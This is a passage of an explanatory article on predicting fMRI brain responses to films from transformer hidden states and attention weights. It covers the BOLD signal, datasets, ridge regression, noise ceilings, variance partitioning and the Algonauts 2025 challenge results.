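# Predicting fMRI responses to movies from transformer hidden states and attention weights, and what the comparison says about the models

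## What does fMRI measure during a film, and what can be read out of a transformer?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity across the whole brain, without surgery, by tracking changes in the oxygen content of the blood. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many models of sound and video. Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have compared the two by playing a film or a story to people in a scanner, running the same material (usually the transcript, sometimes also the soundtrack and the pictures) through a transformer, and testing whether the numbers inside the network predict the fMRI signal. They often do, to a modest degree. It is much harder to work out whether a good prediction is evidence about the brain, about the network, or mostly about the film that both received. The answer depends a good deal on what the fMRI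 data and the network's numbers represent.

### The BOLD signal

When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, and blood flow increases by more than is needed to replace it. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the local rise in blood flow at 30 to 50 per cent and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10 to 15 per cent. The patch therefore ends up with less deoxygenated haemoglobin than before. Deoxygenated haemoglobin distorts the surrounding magnetic field and darkens the scanner's image, so when there is less of it the image brightens slightly. This brightening is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It is about 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of the baseline and is mixed with a lot of noise. Breathing, for instance, changes the carbon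 dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels and shifts the signal across the entire brain.

The signal is also slow. It peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline. Film dialogue runs at perhaps two or three words a second, so the response to any one word overlaps with the responses to dozens of others. The usual way to correct for the delay is to shift the signal in time. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, pair each stretch of brain signal with the stimulus from five seconds earlier. A fixed shift is a rough correction because the delay differs between people and between brain regions. Proulx and Farivar (2026), in *BOLD response delays represent local cortical processing*, point to evidence that the delay also changes with the stimulus at a single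 spot in the brain, which differences in blood vessels cannot fully explain.

*What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) draws on experiments that combined scanning with electrode recordings in the visual cortex of monkeys. The blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal that fMRI measures followed a region's input and internal processing more closely than it followed the spikes the region sent out, and it stayed at full strength in cases where spiking had stopped. Logothetis also warns that the signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition.

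Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside BOLD while 40 volunteers did arithmetic or recalled episodes from their own lives. In about 40 per cent of the places where BOLD changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions where BOLD rises when people remember their past and falls when they do sums. *Task-evoked deactivations* reports that glucose use also rose during a task in some regions where BOLD was flat or falling.

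Both studies used laboratory tasks, so the 40 per cent figure may not hold for films. An encoding model, the fitted function that predicts the BOLD signal from features of the stimulus, can give any feature a positive or a negative weight. It can therefore predict BOLD equally well where BOLD and metabolism change in opposite directions and where they change together. High accuracy is evidence that the features track something in the film that the blood supply responds to, but it doesn't show how many neurons fired or whether they were exciting or inhibiting their neighbours.

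### TRs, voxels and parcels

The scanner takes a series of three-dimensional pictures, usually one every one to two seconds. This interval is called the repetition time, or TR. In the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling (CNeuroMod), a Montreal project that supplies most of the data for research on whole films, the TR is 1.49 seconds. According to the project's documentation, *MRI*, each picture has 60 slices of 96 by 96 voxels, which are cubes 2 mm on a side. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an average density of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, or about 320,000 neurons per voxel.

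Many film studies then average voxels into larger regions called parcels. For *TRIBE* (2025), a brain-prediction model built on CNeuroMod data, the researchers averaged the voxels within each of 1,000 parcels from the Schaefer atlas, a standard map of the cortex. If the cortex has ten billion neurons, the round number Logothetis uses, each parcel contains about ten million. Averaging suppresses noise and makes different people's brains comparable, but it blurs any detail finer than the parcel. For example, the signals from two neighbouring patches that respond in opposite ways will partly cancel. The successor model from d'Ascoli and colleagues drops parcels and predicts responses at 20,484 points on the cortical surface and in 8,802 voxels in deeper structures.

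In the parcel version of the comparison, the brain data form a table with one row per TR. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) represents one viewer's cortex at one TR as a list of 1,000 numbers. CNeuroMod has about 55 hours of fMRI per person for the first six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, according to *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025). At one brain image every 1.49 seconds, that makes roughly 133,000 rows of 1,000 numbers for each viewer.

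### From isolated sentences to films and stories

For a long time, most fMRI research on language relied on contrasts. The experimenter showed, say, complete sentences in one condition and scrambled word lists in another, subtracted one response from the other, and attributed the difference to whatever distinguished the two conditions. This design isolates a single factor well. But Aliko, Huang and colleagues (2020) are probably right, in *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli*, that such simplified stimuli often bear little resemblance to what a brain ordinarily encounters. A list of contrasts also does not explain how someone follows a plot for two hours.

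Films and spoken stories, the main kinds of naturalistic stimulus, also have practical advantages. *A neuroimaging dataset combining movie-watching, eye-tracking, sensorimotor mapping, and cognitive tasks* lists greater immersion and attentiveness, and less head movement, which matters because even tiny movements corrupt the images. But the experimenter gives up control, because faces, music, voices, camera cuts and the meaning of the dialogue all change together, and there is no matched condition to subtract. To analyse such a recording, researchers need a numerical description of the stimulus at every moment, which transformers now provide.

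Even "naturalistic" fMRI experiments differ from ordinary film viewing. Participants in Courtois NeuroMod (CNeuroMod) lay in a scanner with their heads in custom-milled foam. The project's *Datasets* reports that the team cut each *Friends* episode in two and each film into segments of about ten minutes, and that everyone watched in English although three of the six participants are native French speakers. A copying error also swapped the first and sixth episodes of season one. Studies with more participants scan each one for less time. *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli* analyses a subset of Aliko and colleagues' Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb) in which 20 people watched *500 Days of Summer* once, in a single session of 5,470 seconds plus at least one break.

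These datasets come up most often. The totals come from d'Ascoli and colleagues, and the hours per person are the total divided by the number of people.

| Dataset | People | Hours of fMRI | Hours per person | Stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNeuroMod | 4 | 268.7 | 67 | Six seasons of *Friends*, three feature films, one nature documentary |
| Human Connectome Project films | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 | About an hour of film |
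| NNDb | 86 | 160.6 | 1.9 | One of ten full-length films for each person |
| Narratives | 321 | 146.6 | 0.5 | Spoken stories |
| Le Petit Prince | 112 | 180.2 | 1.6 | *The Little Prince*, read aloud |
| LeBel | 8 | 85.8 | 11 | Spoken stories from the podcast *The Moth* |

Half of these datasets contain no pictures, so results from Narratives or LeBel are about listening. The hours per person matter just as much. Four people with 67 hours each allow a detailed model of each brain but give weak support for claims about people in general. The reverse is true of 321 people with half an hour each. CNeuroMod is larger than the table suggests. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) reports about 200 hours for each of six participants, including 70 hours of *Friends*, but only four of the six have made their data available without restrictions.

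Scanner strength also varies between datasets, and the noise varies with it. The Human Connectome Project used a 7-tesla scanner and CNeuroMod a 3-tesla one. NNDb appears to have used a 1.5-tesla scanner, according to *Anxiety and amygdala connectivity during movie-watching* and the white-matter study, although d'Ascoli and colleagues list it as 3-tesla. Accuracy figures from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even when the model and scoring are the same.

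### One token through one layer

Suppose a character in a film says, "I read the letter and burned it." We can see what a transformer holds by following the word "it" through BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is much smaller than current models, but it has the same kinds of parts, and much of the brain research on transformer attention uses it.

The software first splits the line into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This line has eight tokens, seven words and a full stop, and BERT adds a marker at each end, making ten. A lookup table supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the model adds information about the token's position. At this stage the vector for "it" depends only on the word and its position, so it contains no information about letters or fires.

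The ten vectors then enter the first of 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads working in parallel, and each head has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by these matrices produces three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query of "it" describes what would be relevant to this token, the key of "letter" describes what that token has to offer, and the value of "letter" is the content that gets passed along if the two match. The head measures the match by multiplying query and key number by number and summing the products. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, and the keys stacked likewise in $K$, the attention weights are

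$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a key, here 64, so that the head divides every match by 8. Softmax raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the row, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

In an invented example, "it" might score 3 against "letter" in one head after the division by 8, 1 against "burned", and 0 against each of the other eight tokens, including itself. Softmax then gives "letter" a weight of 0.65, "burned" 0.09, and the rest about 0.03 each. Without the division, the scores would have been 24, 8 and 0, and "letter" would have received almost all the weight. Weights this uneven make a network hard to train, which is why the formula includes the square root.

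The head's output for "it" is a vector of 64 numbers, the sum of all ten value vectors, each multiplied by its weight (0.65 times the value of "letter", plus 0.09 times the value of "burned", and so on). The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers again, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the layer's input vector. The feed-forward block then expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses it back to 768. The layer adds this result to the vector it had before the block. After some rescaling, the sum is the hidden state of "it" at layer 1 and the input to layer 2.

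Each step adds to the existing hidden state, so by layer 12 the vector for "it" can carry traces of the original word and of every attention head and feed-forward block so far. The feed-forward blocks handle each token separately, so only the attention heads move information between tokens. If the final vector for "it" contains information about a letter, that information came through an attention head in some layer.

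This leaves researchers with three different things to extract from the network. For our ten-token line, these are 92,160 hidden-state values across the 12 layers, 92,160 head-output values, and 14,400 attention weights (144 heads, each with a ten-by-ten matrix). An attention weight describes where a head takes information from, but not the information itself, which is in the head outputs and hidden states. If "letter" were changed to "contract", for example, the weight from "it" to that word could stay at 0.65, but the head output would change because it contains the value vector of a different word.

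Larger models keep this layout with more layers and longer vectors. In BERT, every token can draw on the tokens before and after it, so the vector for "letter" can already reflect the burning that the viewer has yet to hear about. In models that generate text, such as the Llama model d'Ascoli and colleagues use for the transcript, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which is closer to a viewer's position. Transformers for video use the same arithmetic, but their tokens are small patches of the picture over a few frames.

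"Attention" means different things in psychology and in transformers. In psychology it is a limited capacity, so a viewer who concentrates on a face misses the clock behind it, and a bored viewer misses both. A transformer's attention weights are the output of a fixed formula that all 144 heads apply to every token of a line, and nothing in the formula corresponds to effort or lapses in concentration. Human attention affects the BOLD signal, which Logothetis describes as highly sensitive to slow influences such as arousal and attention. If one viewer is gripped by the burning of the letter and another's mind is wandering, their brain recordings will differ, but the transformer's hidden states and attention weights for the scene will be the same for both.

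## How are model features turned into predictions, and how are these scored?

Hidden states are the same for every viewer, so only the fitting can adapt them to one person's brain. Most studies use a similar procedure, in which researchers run the transcript through the network, align the resulting vectors with the scan times, fit a linear regression from the vectors to the BOLD signal on most of the recordings, and compare its predictions with the held-out recordings. Researchers make choices at each step, and these can change the final score by more than the difference between two competing models.

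### How much text to supply

Researchers must choose the context window, which is how much earlier dialogue the network receives along with each word. *TRIBE* gave a Llama model the 1,024 words of transcript preceding each word. *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (Scholz, Bagga and colleagues, 2025) used the same films and supplied 1,000 words, or roughly six to eight minutes of uninterrupted talk.

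Running a fresh passage of this length for every word takes a lot of compute. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, reduced it for models in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, since one pass through such a model yields a usable hidden state for every token in the passage. They let the context grow to 512 tokens, dropped the oldest part, and continued from 256. The amount of context therefore varies a little, so token 767 of a story comes with 511 earlier tokens and token 768 with only 256.

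BERT also draws on later words, so researchers have to cut its text off at the current moment. Audio models often draw on later input too. The text and video features in *TRIBE* contain information only from the past, but its audio model processes 60-second chunks in both directions, so the audio features for one moment can carry information from later in the chunk.

### From words to TRs

Suppose the character from before says "I read the letter and burned it" just after the 101st TR begins. With a TR of 1.49 seconds, that TR runs from 149.00 to 150.49 seconds and the next one ends at 151.98. "I", "read", "the" and "letter" fall into TR 101, and "and", "burned" and "it" into TR 102. Now take a single one of the 768 numbers in each word's hidden state, with invented values:

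| TR | Words | Values | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | I, read, the, letter | 0.2, 0.6, 0.0, 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 102 | and, burned, it | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The average and the sum rank the two TRs differently. A sum grows with the number of words, so it mixes the rate of speech into every feature. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) summed word scores within each TR for people listening to stories, and found that word rate raised the correlations between all the features. *TRIBE* also sums, but over half-second bins, which puts the words on the same time grid as the audio and video.

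Sorting words into bins is crude for a word that straddles a boundary. Antonello and colleagues, and Kolling and Toneva, instead use Lanczos interpolation, a weighted sum in which a word's weight depends smoothly on its distance in time from the TR. A word near a boundary counts towards both neighbouring TRs, and the interpolation also filters out fluctuations too fast for the scanner to record.

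Scholz and colleagues' main Llama pipeline used the hidden states of the last seven tokens for each TR, twice the average number per TR, at four layers, without averaging them. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, which gives 114,688 per TR. They reduced these to 2,000 or fewer with principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible.

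### Delayed copies

Shifting all features by a fixed time assumes the same BOLD delay in every voxel. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) explains a more flexible correction. Each feature is copied several times, each copy is shifted by a different delay, and the regression fits a separate weight to each copy. A voxel with a slow blood response gets larger weights on the later copies, so the method doesn't assume one response shape for the whole brain.

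For the example, take delays of two, three, four and five TRs, which are 2.98, 4.47, 5.96 and 7.45 seconds. The brain image from TR 105 begins about six seconds after the line does. Its predictors are the features from TRs 103, 102, 101 and 100. If nobody speaks in TRs 100 and 103, those features are zero. Let the fitted weights for our one feature be 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its contribution to the predicted signal is then

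$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.28$$

standard deviations above the parcel's mean. The other 767 features make their own contributions, and the prediction is the total.

Studies use different delays. Antonello and colleagues used 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4 seconds, with films as stimuli and a TR of 0.8 seconds. Scholz and colleagues set a minimum delay of three TRs and then joined the features of one to three successive TRs, which is nearly equivalent. Each delay adds a copy of the features, so four delays turn 768 features into 3,072, each with a weight to estimate for every parcel.

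### Ridge regression

With one row per TR and one column per delayed feature in a matrix $X$, and the BOLD signal of one voxel or parcel in a vector $y$, ridge regression picks the weights $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xb \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second is the sum of squared weights, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$ that the researcher must choose. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares.

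The penalty matters because many features in a hidden state are near-duplicates. Suppose two features are almost identical and the signal follows either of them with a weight of 1. Least squares may give them weights of 50 and −49, because the tiny difference between them happens to match some noise in the training data. On a new film that difference changes, and the prediction is badly wrong. The squares of 50 and −49 add up to 4,901, whereas those of an even split, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to 0.5, so even a small penalty on the squared weights rules out the extreme solution.

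Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along each independent direction of variation in the features by $\sigma/(\sigma + \lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is an eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ that measures how much the features vary along that direction. With a penalty of $\lambda = 100$, a direction with $\sigma = 10{,}000$ keeps 99 per cent of its weight and one with $\sigma = 1$ keeps 1 per cent.

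Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, tried 30 values from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{20}$ on short films, fitting the model on all scanning runs but one and predicting the remaining run. They left out whole runs because consecutive fMRI images are so alike that a shuffled split would leak information about the test data into the training data.

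The penalty can't fully compensate for having too many columns. Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 brain images per listener. Their widest model has hidden states of 12,288 numbers, which four delays turn into 49,152 columns. They suspect that having more columns than images is why accuracy stopped rising for their largest models.

A linear regression can only reweight and add the numbers it receives. Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) defend this restriction because a flexible function could work out a picture's meaning from its pixels, and pixels would then seem to predict a region that responds to meaning. The *TRIBE* team instead replaces ridge regression with an eight-layer transformer, because they doubt that a network's features and the brain's responses are linearly equivalent. This is reasonable for forecasting a brain signal. But if the question is what the language model's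 own states contain, the linear restriction is worth keeping, since a transformer trained to map those states to brain responses can build information that the language model never made explicit.

### Correlating prediction and recording

The researcher then predicts the response to a film or episode not used in the fitting. The prediction accuracy is the Pearson correlation $r$ between the predicted and measured signal over all TRs of that film or episode. In the Algonauts 2025 competition, which both *TRIBE* and Scholz and colleagues entered, the score is $r$ averaged over 1,000 parcels and then over four viewers.

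Correlation ignores scale, so halving every prediction would leave $r$ unchanged. This is convenient because ridge regression tends to make predictions too small. The other common measure, $R^2$, is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the signal. It penalises a wrong scale and can fall below zero. Many studies square $r$ to get a share of variance, so an accuracy of 0.20 corresponds to 4 per cent. This share is small, but most of the variance in a single recording is noise that no model could predict.

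### The noise ceiling

Suppose the signal in a parcel is the sum of a part that repeats whenever the same person watches the same scene, with variance $S$, and noise with variance $N$ that is new each time. The best possible model would predict the repeatable part exactly. Its correlation with the average of $n$ viewings would be

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S + N/n}}$$

The correlation between two viewings, by contrast, is $S/(S+N)$, without the square root. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains that this is because two recordings both contain noise, whereas a perfect prediction contains none. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, two viewings correlate at 0.25 and the ceiling for a single viewing is 0.50. A common mistake, which Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, is to treat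 0.25 as the highest possible correlation. For a model with an accuracy of 0.20, this mistake would inflate the brain score (accuracy divided by ceiling) from 0.40 to 0.80.

Repeating the film or story is the more direct way to estimate the ceiling. Antonello and colleagues played one test story ten times to each listener and averaged the responses. Participants in CNeuroMod watched two of their films, *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, twice. Repeats take more scanning time, and someone who knows how a scene ends may respond differently. The calculation then counts the difference as noise. Maier and colleagues point out that this makes the estimated ceiling too low.

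Most film datasets contain only one viewing per person, so researchers estimate the noise ceiling from the correlation between people's responses. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), a study of spoken stories, correlates one listener's response in a voxel with the average response of all the others in five separate segments, then averages the five correlations to get the voxel's ceiling. This method treats any part of the response particular to one listener as noise, even if it would repeat perfectly. An encoding model fitted to that listener can predict some of it, so the model's score can exceed the ceiling.

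Maier and colleagues worked out the size of the error. As the number of people grows, the estimate approaches the true single-viewing ceiling multiplied by the cosine similarity between one person's response pattern and the group's. If that similarity is 0.7, a true ceiling of 0.50 becomes 0.35. The table applies these formulas to an invented parcel whose noise is three times its signal, and to an invented model that always reaches 40 per cent of the possible correlation.

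| Recording to predict | Accuracy | Ceiling | Brain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viewing | 0.20 | 0.50, from repeated viewing | 0.40 |
| Average of two viewings | 0.25 | 0.63, from repeated viewing | 0.40 |
| Average of ten viewings | 0.35 | 0.88, from repeated viewing | 0.40 |
| One viewing | 0.20 | 0.63, the two-viewing ceiling misapplied | 0.32 |
| One viewing | 0.20 | 0.35, from correlation between people | 0.57 |

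Every row uses the same model and the same brain. Averaging ten viewings nearly doubles raw accuracy, and the brain score ranges from 0.32 to 0.57 depending on the ceiling.

*TRIBE* uses the two-viewing formula, which is right if the accuracy also comes from the average of two viewings, and too strict if it comes from single viewings. *TRIBE* reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and describes this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it is nearer 30 per cent.

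Some studies include the person's own recording in the group average. This inflates the ceiling estimate, because the recording is partly being correlated with itself. With $n$ people and no common signal, the expected correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.50 for four people. Maier and colleagues show that this bias shrinks as the group grows, and that when people's responses differ, the estimate eventually falls below the true ceiling. In their simulations of a film dataset, this happened with about eight or more people.

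A more elaborate method fits a regression that predicts one person's signal from everybody else's voxels. In principle it can reach the true ceiling, since it can recombine the group's responses to suit the individual, but in practice there is too little data to fit it well. Maier and colleagues tried it on recordings of 16 people watching a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock*, with 9,345 voxels from the other 15 viewers as predictors and only 1,976 time points. The estimated ceiling was higher than the simple correlation between people, but in matching simulations, where the true ceiling is known, the estimate was far too low.

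When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they advise giving a range from the raw accuracy to that accuracy divided by the bound, capped at 1. For the invented parcel with a ceiling estimated from other people, the range is 0.20 to 0.57, which contains the true value of 0.40. This range is uncomfortably wide, but it probably reflects the real uncertainty for most films.

Very noisy voxels cause a separate problem, because dividing by a ceiling near zero produces absurd scores. Antonello and colleagues raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25 before dividing. Kolling and Toneva kept only voxels with a ceiling above 0.4. An average over only those voxels describes the cleaner parts of the recording and should not be compared with an average over the whole cortex.

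### Several feature sets at once

Testing whether attention adds anything to hidden states requires putting both into one regression. The two feature sets can differ greatly in size. One layer of BERT supplies a hidden state of 768 numbers, while the head outputs of all 12 layers total 9,216. Ordinary ridge regression applies the same penalty $\lambda$ to both sets, which distorts the comparison.

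If the same useful information, such as whether anybody is speaking, appears identically in one hidden-state feature and twelve head-output features, ridge regression gives all thirteen columns the same weight, because an even spread has the smallest sum of squares. Twelve thirteenths of the prediction then come from the head outputs, although both sets contain the same information. The larger set also offers many more chances to fit noise, so cross-validation may raise the single penalty so far that it also shrinks useful hidden-state weights.

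Banded ridge regression gives each feature set its own penalty. For hidden states $X_1$ and head outputs $X_2$, it minimises

$$\lVert y - X_1 b_1 - X_2 b_2 \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert b_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert b_2 \rVert^2$$

In the example, setting $\lambda_2$ to twelve times $\lambda_1$ restores an even split. The method is equivalent to rescaling the features before ordinary ridge regression. Dividing a feature set by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its penalty by 100. Cross-validation can also raise one penalty so far that its feature set practically drops out of the model. Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) describe a case with silent film clips, where labels for the objects and actions in a scene predicted even the early visual areas when used alone. This happened because certain kinds of object tend to appear with certain kinds of motion. When measurements of motion were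 added, the regression effectively dropped the labels in those areas.

This selection has two weaknesses. First, if two feature sets carry the same information, the choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on where the search for penalties started, so a dropped set may contain everything the kept one does. Second, the search is hard because thirty candidate penalties for each of five feature sets make 24.3 million combinations, so researchers usually try a random selection. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) tried up to 1,000 random combinations, and warns that a set which improves predictions on the validation data can still make them worse on the test data.

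### Splitting the explained variance

Variance partitioning turns a comparison of feature sets into three numbers, and needs three fits: one for each set alone and one for both together. Take some invented results. Hidden states alone explain 0.040 of the variance in a parcel, attention features alone explain 0.030, and the joint model explains 0.042. Then

- attention adds $0.042 - 0.040 = 0.002$ to hidden states,
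- hidden states add $0.042 - 0.030 = 0.012$ to attention,
- and the shared part is $0.040 + 0.030 - 0.042 = 0.028$.

The three parts sum to 0.042. Attention by itself explains three quarters as much variance as hidden states do, but hidden states also explain nearly all of that variance. Adding attention to hidden states explains an extra 0.002 of the variance, which raises the correlation from 0.200 to 0.205. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* divides by the square of the noise ceiling to express explained variance as a share of the explainable variance. With a ceiling of 0.50, the extra share is 0.002 / 0.25, or 0.8 per cent.

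Kolling and Toneva report that 65 hand-defined properties of meaning make a unique contribution of only 0.0007 beyond a Llama model. A contribution this small could easily come out negative, since the joint model may score below the smaller model on test data. They accept it as real because it was positive in all seven listeners and larger than almost all the values they obtained after scrambling the match between predictions and responses.

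The more serious problem is that one feature set's unique contribution depends on how good the *other* set is. In *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) measured how much visual features of still photographs added to written descriptions of the same pictures. In regions that respond to places, vision added more beside a 10-word caption than beside a 41-word narrative. But it added less beside four captions joined to match the narrative's length than beside the narrative, although the brain data and the visual features had not changed. Similarly, attention's unique contribution can look larger when it is compared with hidden states from a poorly chosen layer or a shorter context window, even if the attention features are the same.

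The shared part needs similar caution. Two feature sets can overlap because both track meaning or because both rise whenever somebody talks, and the calculation gives 0.028 in either case.

Variance partitioning also becomes impractical with many feature sets, because $m$ sets require $2^m - 1$ fits. The 22 sets in one analysis by Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2022) would require over four million. They propose the product measure instead, which needs only the joint fit. It splits the joint prediction into the part from each set and gives each part a share of $R^2$, with the shares adding up to the total. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* uses it to divide the variance explained in film responses among social, descriptive and visual features. However, the product measure does not separate unique from shared variance, so it can't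 show whether attention adds anything that hidden states lack.

### Representational similarity analysis

Some studies compare models and brains without fitting weights. In representational similarity analysis, the researcher takes a set of moments or stimuli, say 100 scenes, and computes how different the network's vectors are for each of the 4,950 pairs. The same calculation on the voxels of a brain region gives a second list of differences, and the score is the correlation between the two lists. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* uses the rank correlation between the model's list and each participant's, averaged over participants.

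This kind of score is high when scenes that are far apart in the network are also far apart in the brain. The method estimates no weights, so it cannot overfit them and needs no regularization penalty. It also doesn't require matching voxels across people. Maier and colleagues note that the correlation between people does not underestimate the ceiling on this score, whereas it does for encoding models fitted to each person separately.

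The drawback of representational similarity is that every feature counts at its original strength. If only 5 of the 768 numbers in a hidden state track something that a region responds to, an encoding model can put its weight on those five, but the other 763 will probably outweigh them in the similarity calculation. A network can therefore do well with ridge regression and badly on representational similarity for the same film and brain. The encoding result is evidence that the hidden states contain the information, and the similarity result is evidence about how much of the hidden states it takes up.

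## How accurately can brain responses to whole movies be predicted?

The best models in the Algonauts 2025 challenge reached a correlation of about 0.32 with the BOLD signal on new episodes of the sitcom that supplied most of their training data, and about 0.21 on unfamiliar films. In the challenge, 263 teams tried to predict brain recordings that the organisers had withheld. All the teams had the same viewers, parcels and scoring rule, so their results are easier to compare than accuracy figures from separate studies.

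### The Algonauts 2025 challenge

Gifford and colleagues gave the teams about 65 hours of fMRI recordings from each of four CNeuroMod participants, averaged within 1,000 brain parcels, along with the video, soundtrack and time-stamped transcript. The first six seasons of *Friends* made up 55 hours. The other ten came from *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the nature documentary *Life*.

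The competition had two stages. From January to July 2025, teams could submit predictions for ten hours of *Friends* season 7 as often as they liked. From 6 to 13 July, each team could submit predictions at most ten times for two hours of material that the organisers had kept secret, and only these scores decided the winners. Gifford and colleagues gave three reasons for testing on unfamiliar material. A model that fails on it is a poor basis for general claims about the brain, the kinds of film it fails on can show what it misses, and models with similar scores on familiar material may differ on unfamiliar material.

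The secret material had little in common with a sitcom. It included clips from *Pulp Fiction*, the Japanese animation *Princess Mononoke*, the French-language programme *Passe-partout*, the stick-figure animation *World of Tomorrow*, the nature series *Planet Earth*, and the silent Charlie Chaplin film *The Pawnshop*. The organisers scored each film separately before averaging. Their baseline, a linear model fitted to visual, audio and language features, scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on these films.

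*TRIBE*, from Meta, won. Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025) came second with *VIBE*, which uses two transformers in sequence. Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf came third with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a running summary forward (*Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies*, 2025). The Medical AI Research Center (MedARC) came fourth with a linear model (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs*, 2025).

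| Place | Entry | What maps the features to the brain | Models averaged | Score on unfamiliar films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRIBE | Transformer | 1,000 | 0.2146 |
| 2 | VIBE | Two transformers | 20 | 0.2096 |
| 3 | Eren and colleagues | Recurrent networks | 100 | 0.2094 |
| 4 | MedARC | Linear layers and a convolution over time | Best 5 of 49 for each parcel | 0.2085 |
| – | Organisers' baseline | Linear regression | 1 | 0.09 |

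On *Friends* season 7 the order was different, with VIBE at 0.3198 narrowly ahead of TRIBE at 0.3195.

### The common recipe

The leading teams all used similar methods. They ran the films through large pretrained networks for text, sound and pictures, such as the language model Llama 3.2 and the video model V-JEPA 2, and recorded the hidden states without changing the networks' weights. They then trained a much smaller network to convert the hidden states into BOLD predictions for all four viewers, with some adjustment for each person, and averaged the predictions of many such networks. *TRIBE* reached 0.31 by combining text, sound and pictures, compared with 0.25 for its best single source.

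Sixty-five hours of film is far too little to learn from scratch what speech or faces are, so it makes sense to use frozen networks that have already learned this from vast amounts of other material.

Averaging works because each network starts from random weights, so two training runs produce slightly different predictions. The part they share is mostly useful, and the differences are mostly error. If $M$ equally accurate models each reach a correlation of $r_1$ with the brain signal, and the predictions of any two of them correlate at $\rho$, the average of their standardised predictions reaches

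$$r_M = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}}$$

With invented values of $r_1 = 0.300$ and $\rho = 0.92$, averaging 20 models gives a score of 0.312, and adding more models could never raise it above 0.313. Schad and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.011 to 0.012 from averaging 20 runs, and adding more runs made little difference.

The *TRIBE* team trained 1,000 models with varied settings, measured each model's accuracy in each parcel on held-out recordings, and averaged their predictions, giving the more accurate models more weight in that parcel. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, suggest that this weighting decided the competition. As members of the MedARC team, they have some interest in playing down the winner's architecture, but the scores support their view. MedARC's averaging gained 0.011 over its best single model, almost twice the gap of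 0.006 between first and fourth place. When the team averaged the best 20 models for each parcel instead of the best five, its score rose to 0.2117, which would have earned second place if submitted in time. Schad and colleagues reached 0.2125 after the contest by fixing minor bugs.

### A transformer against a linear model

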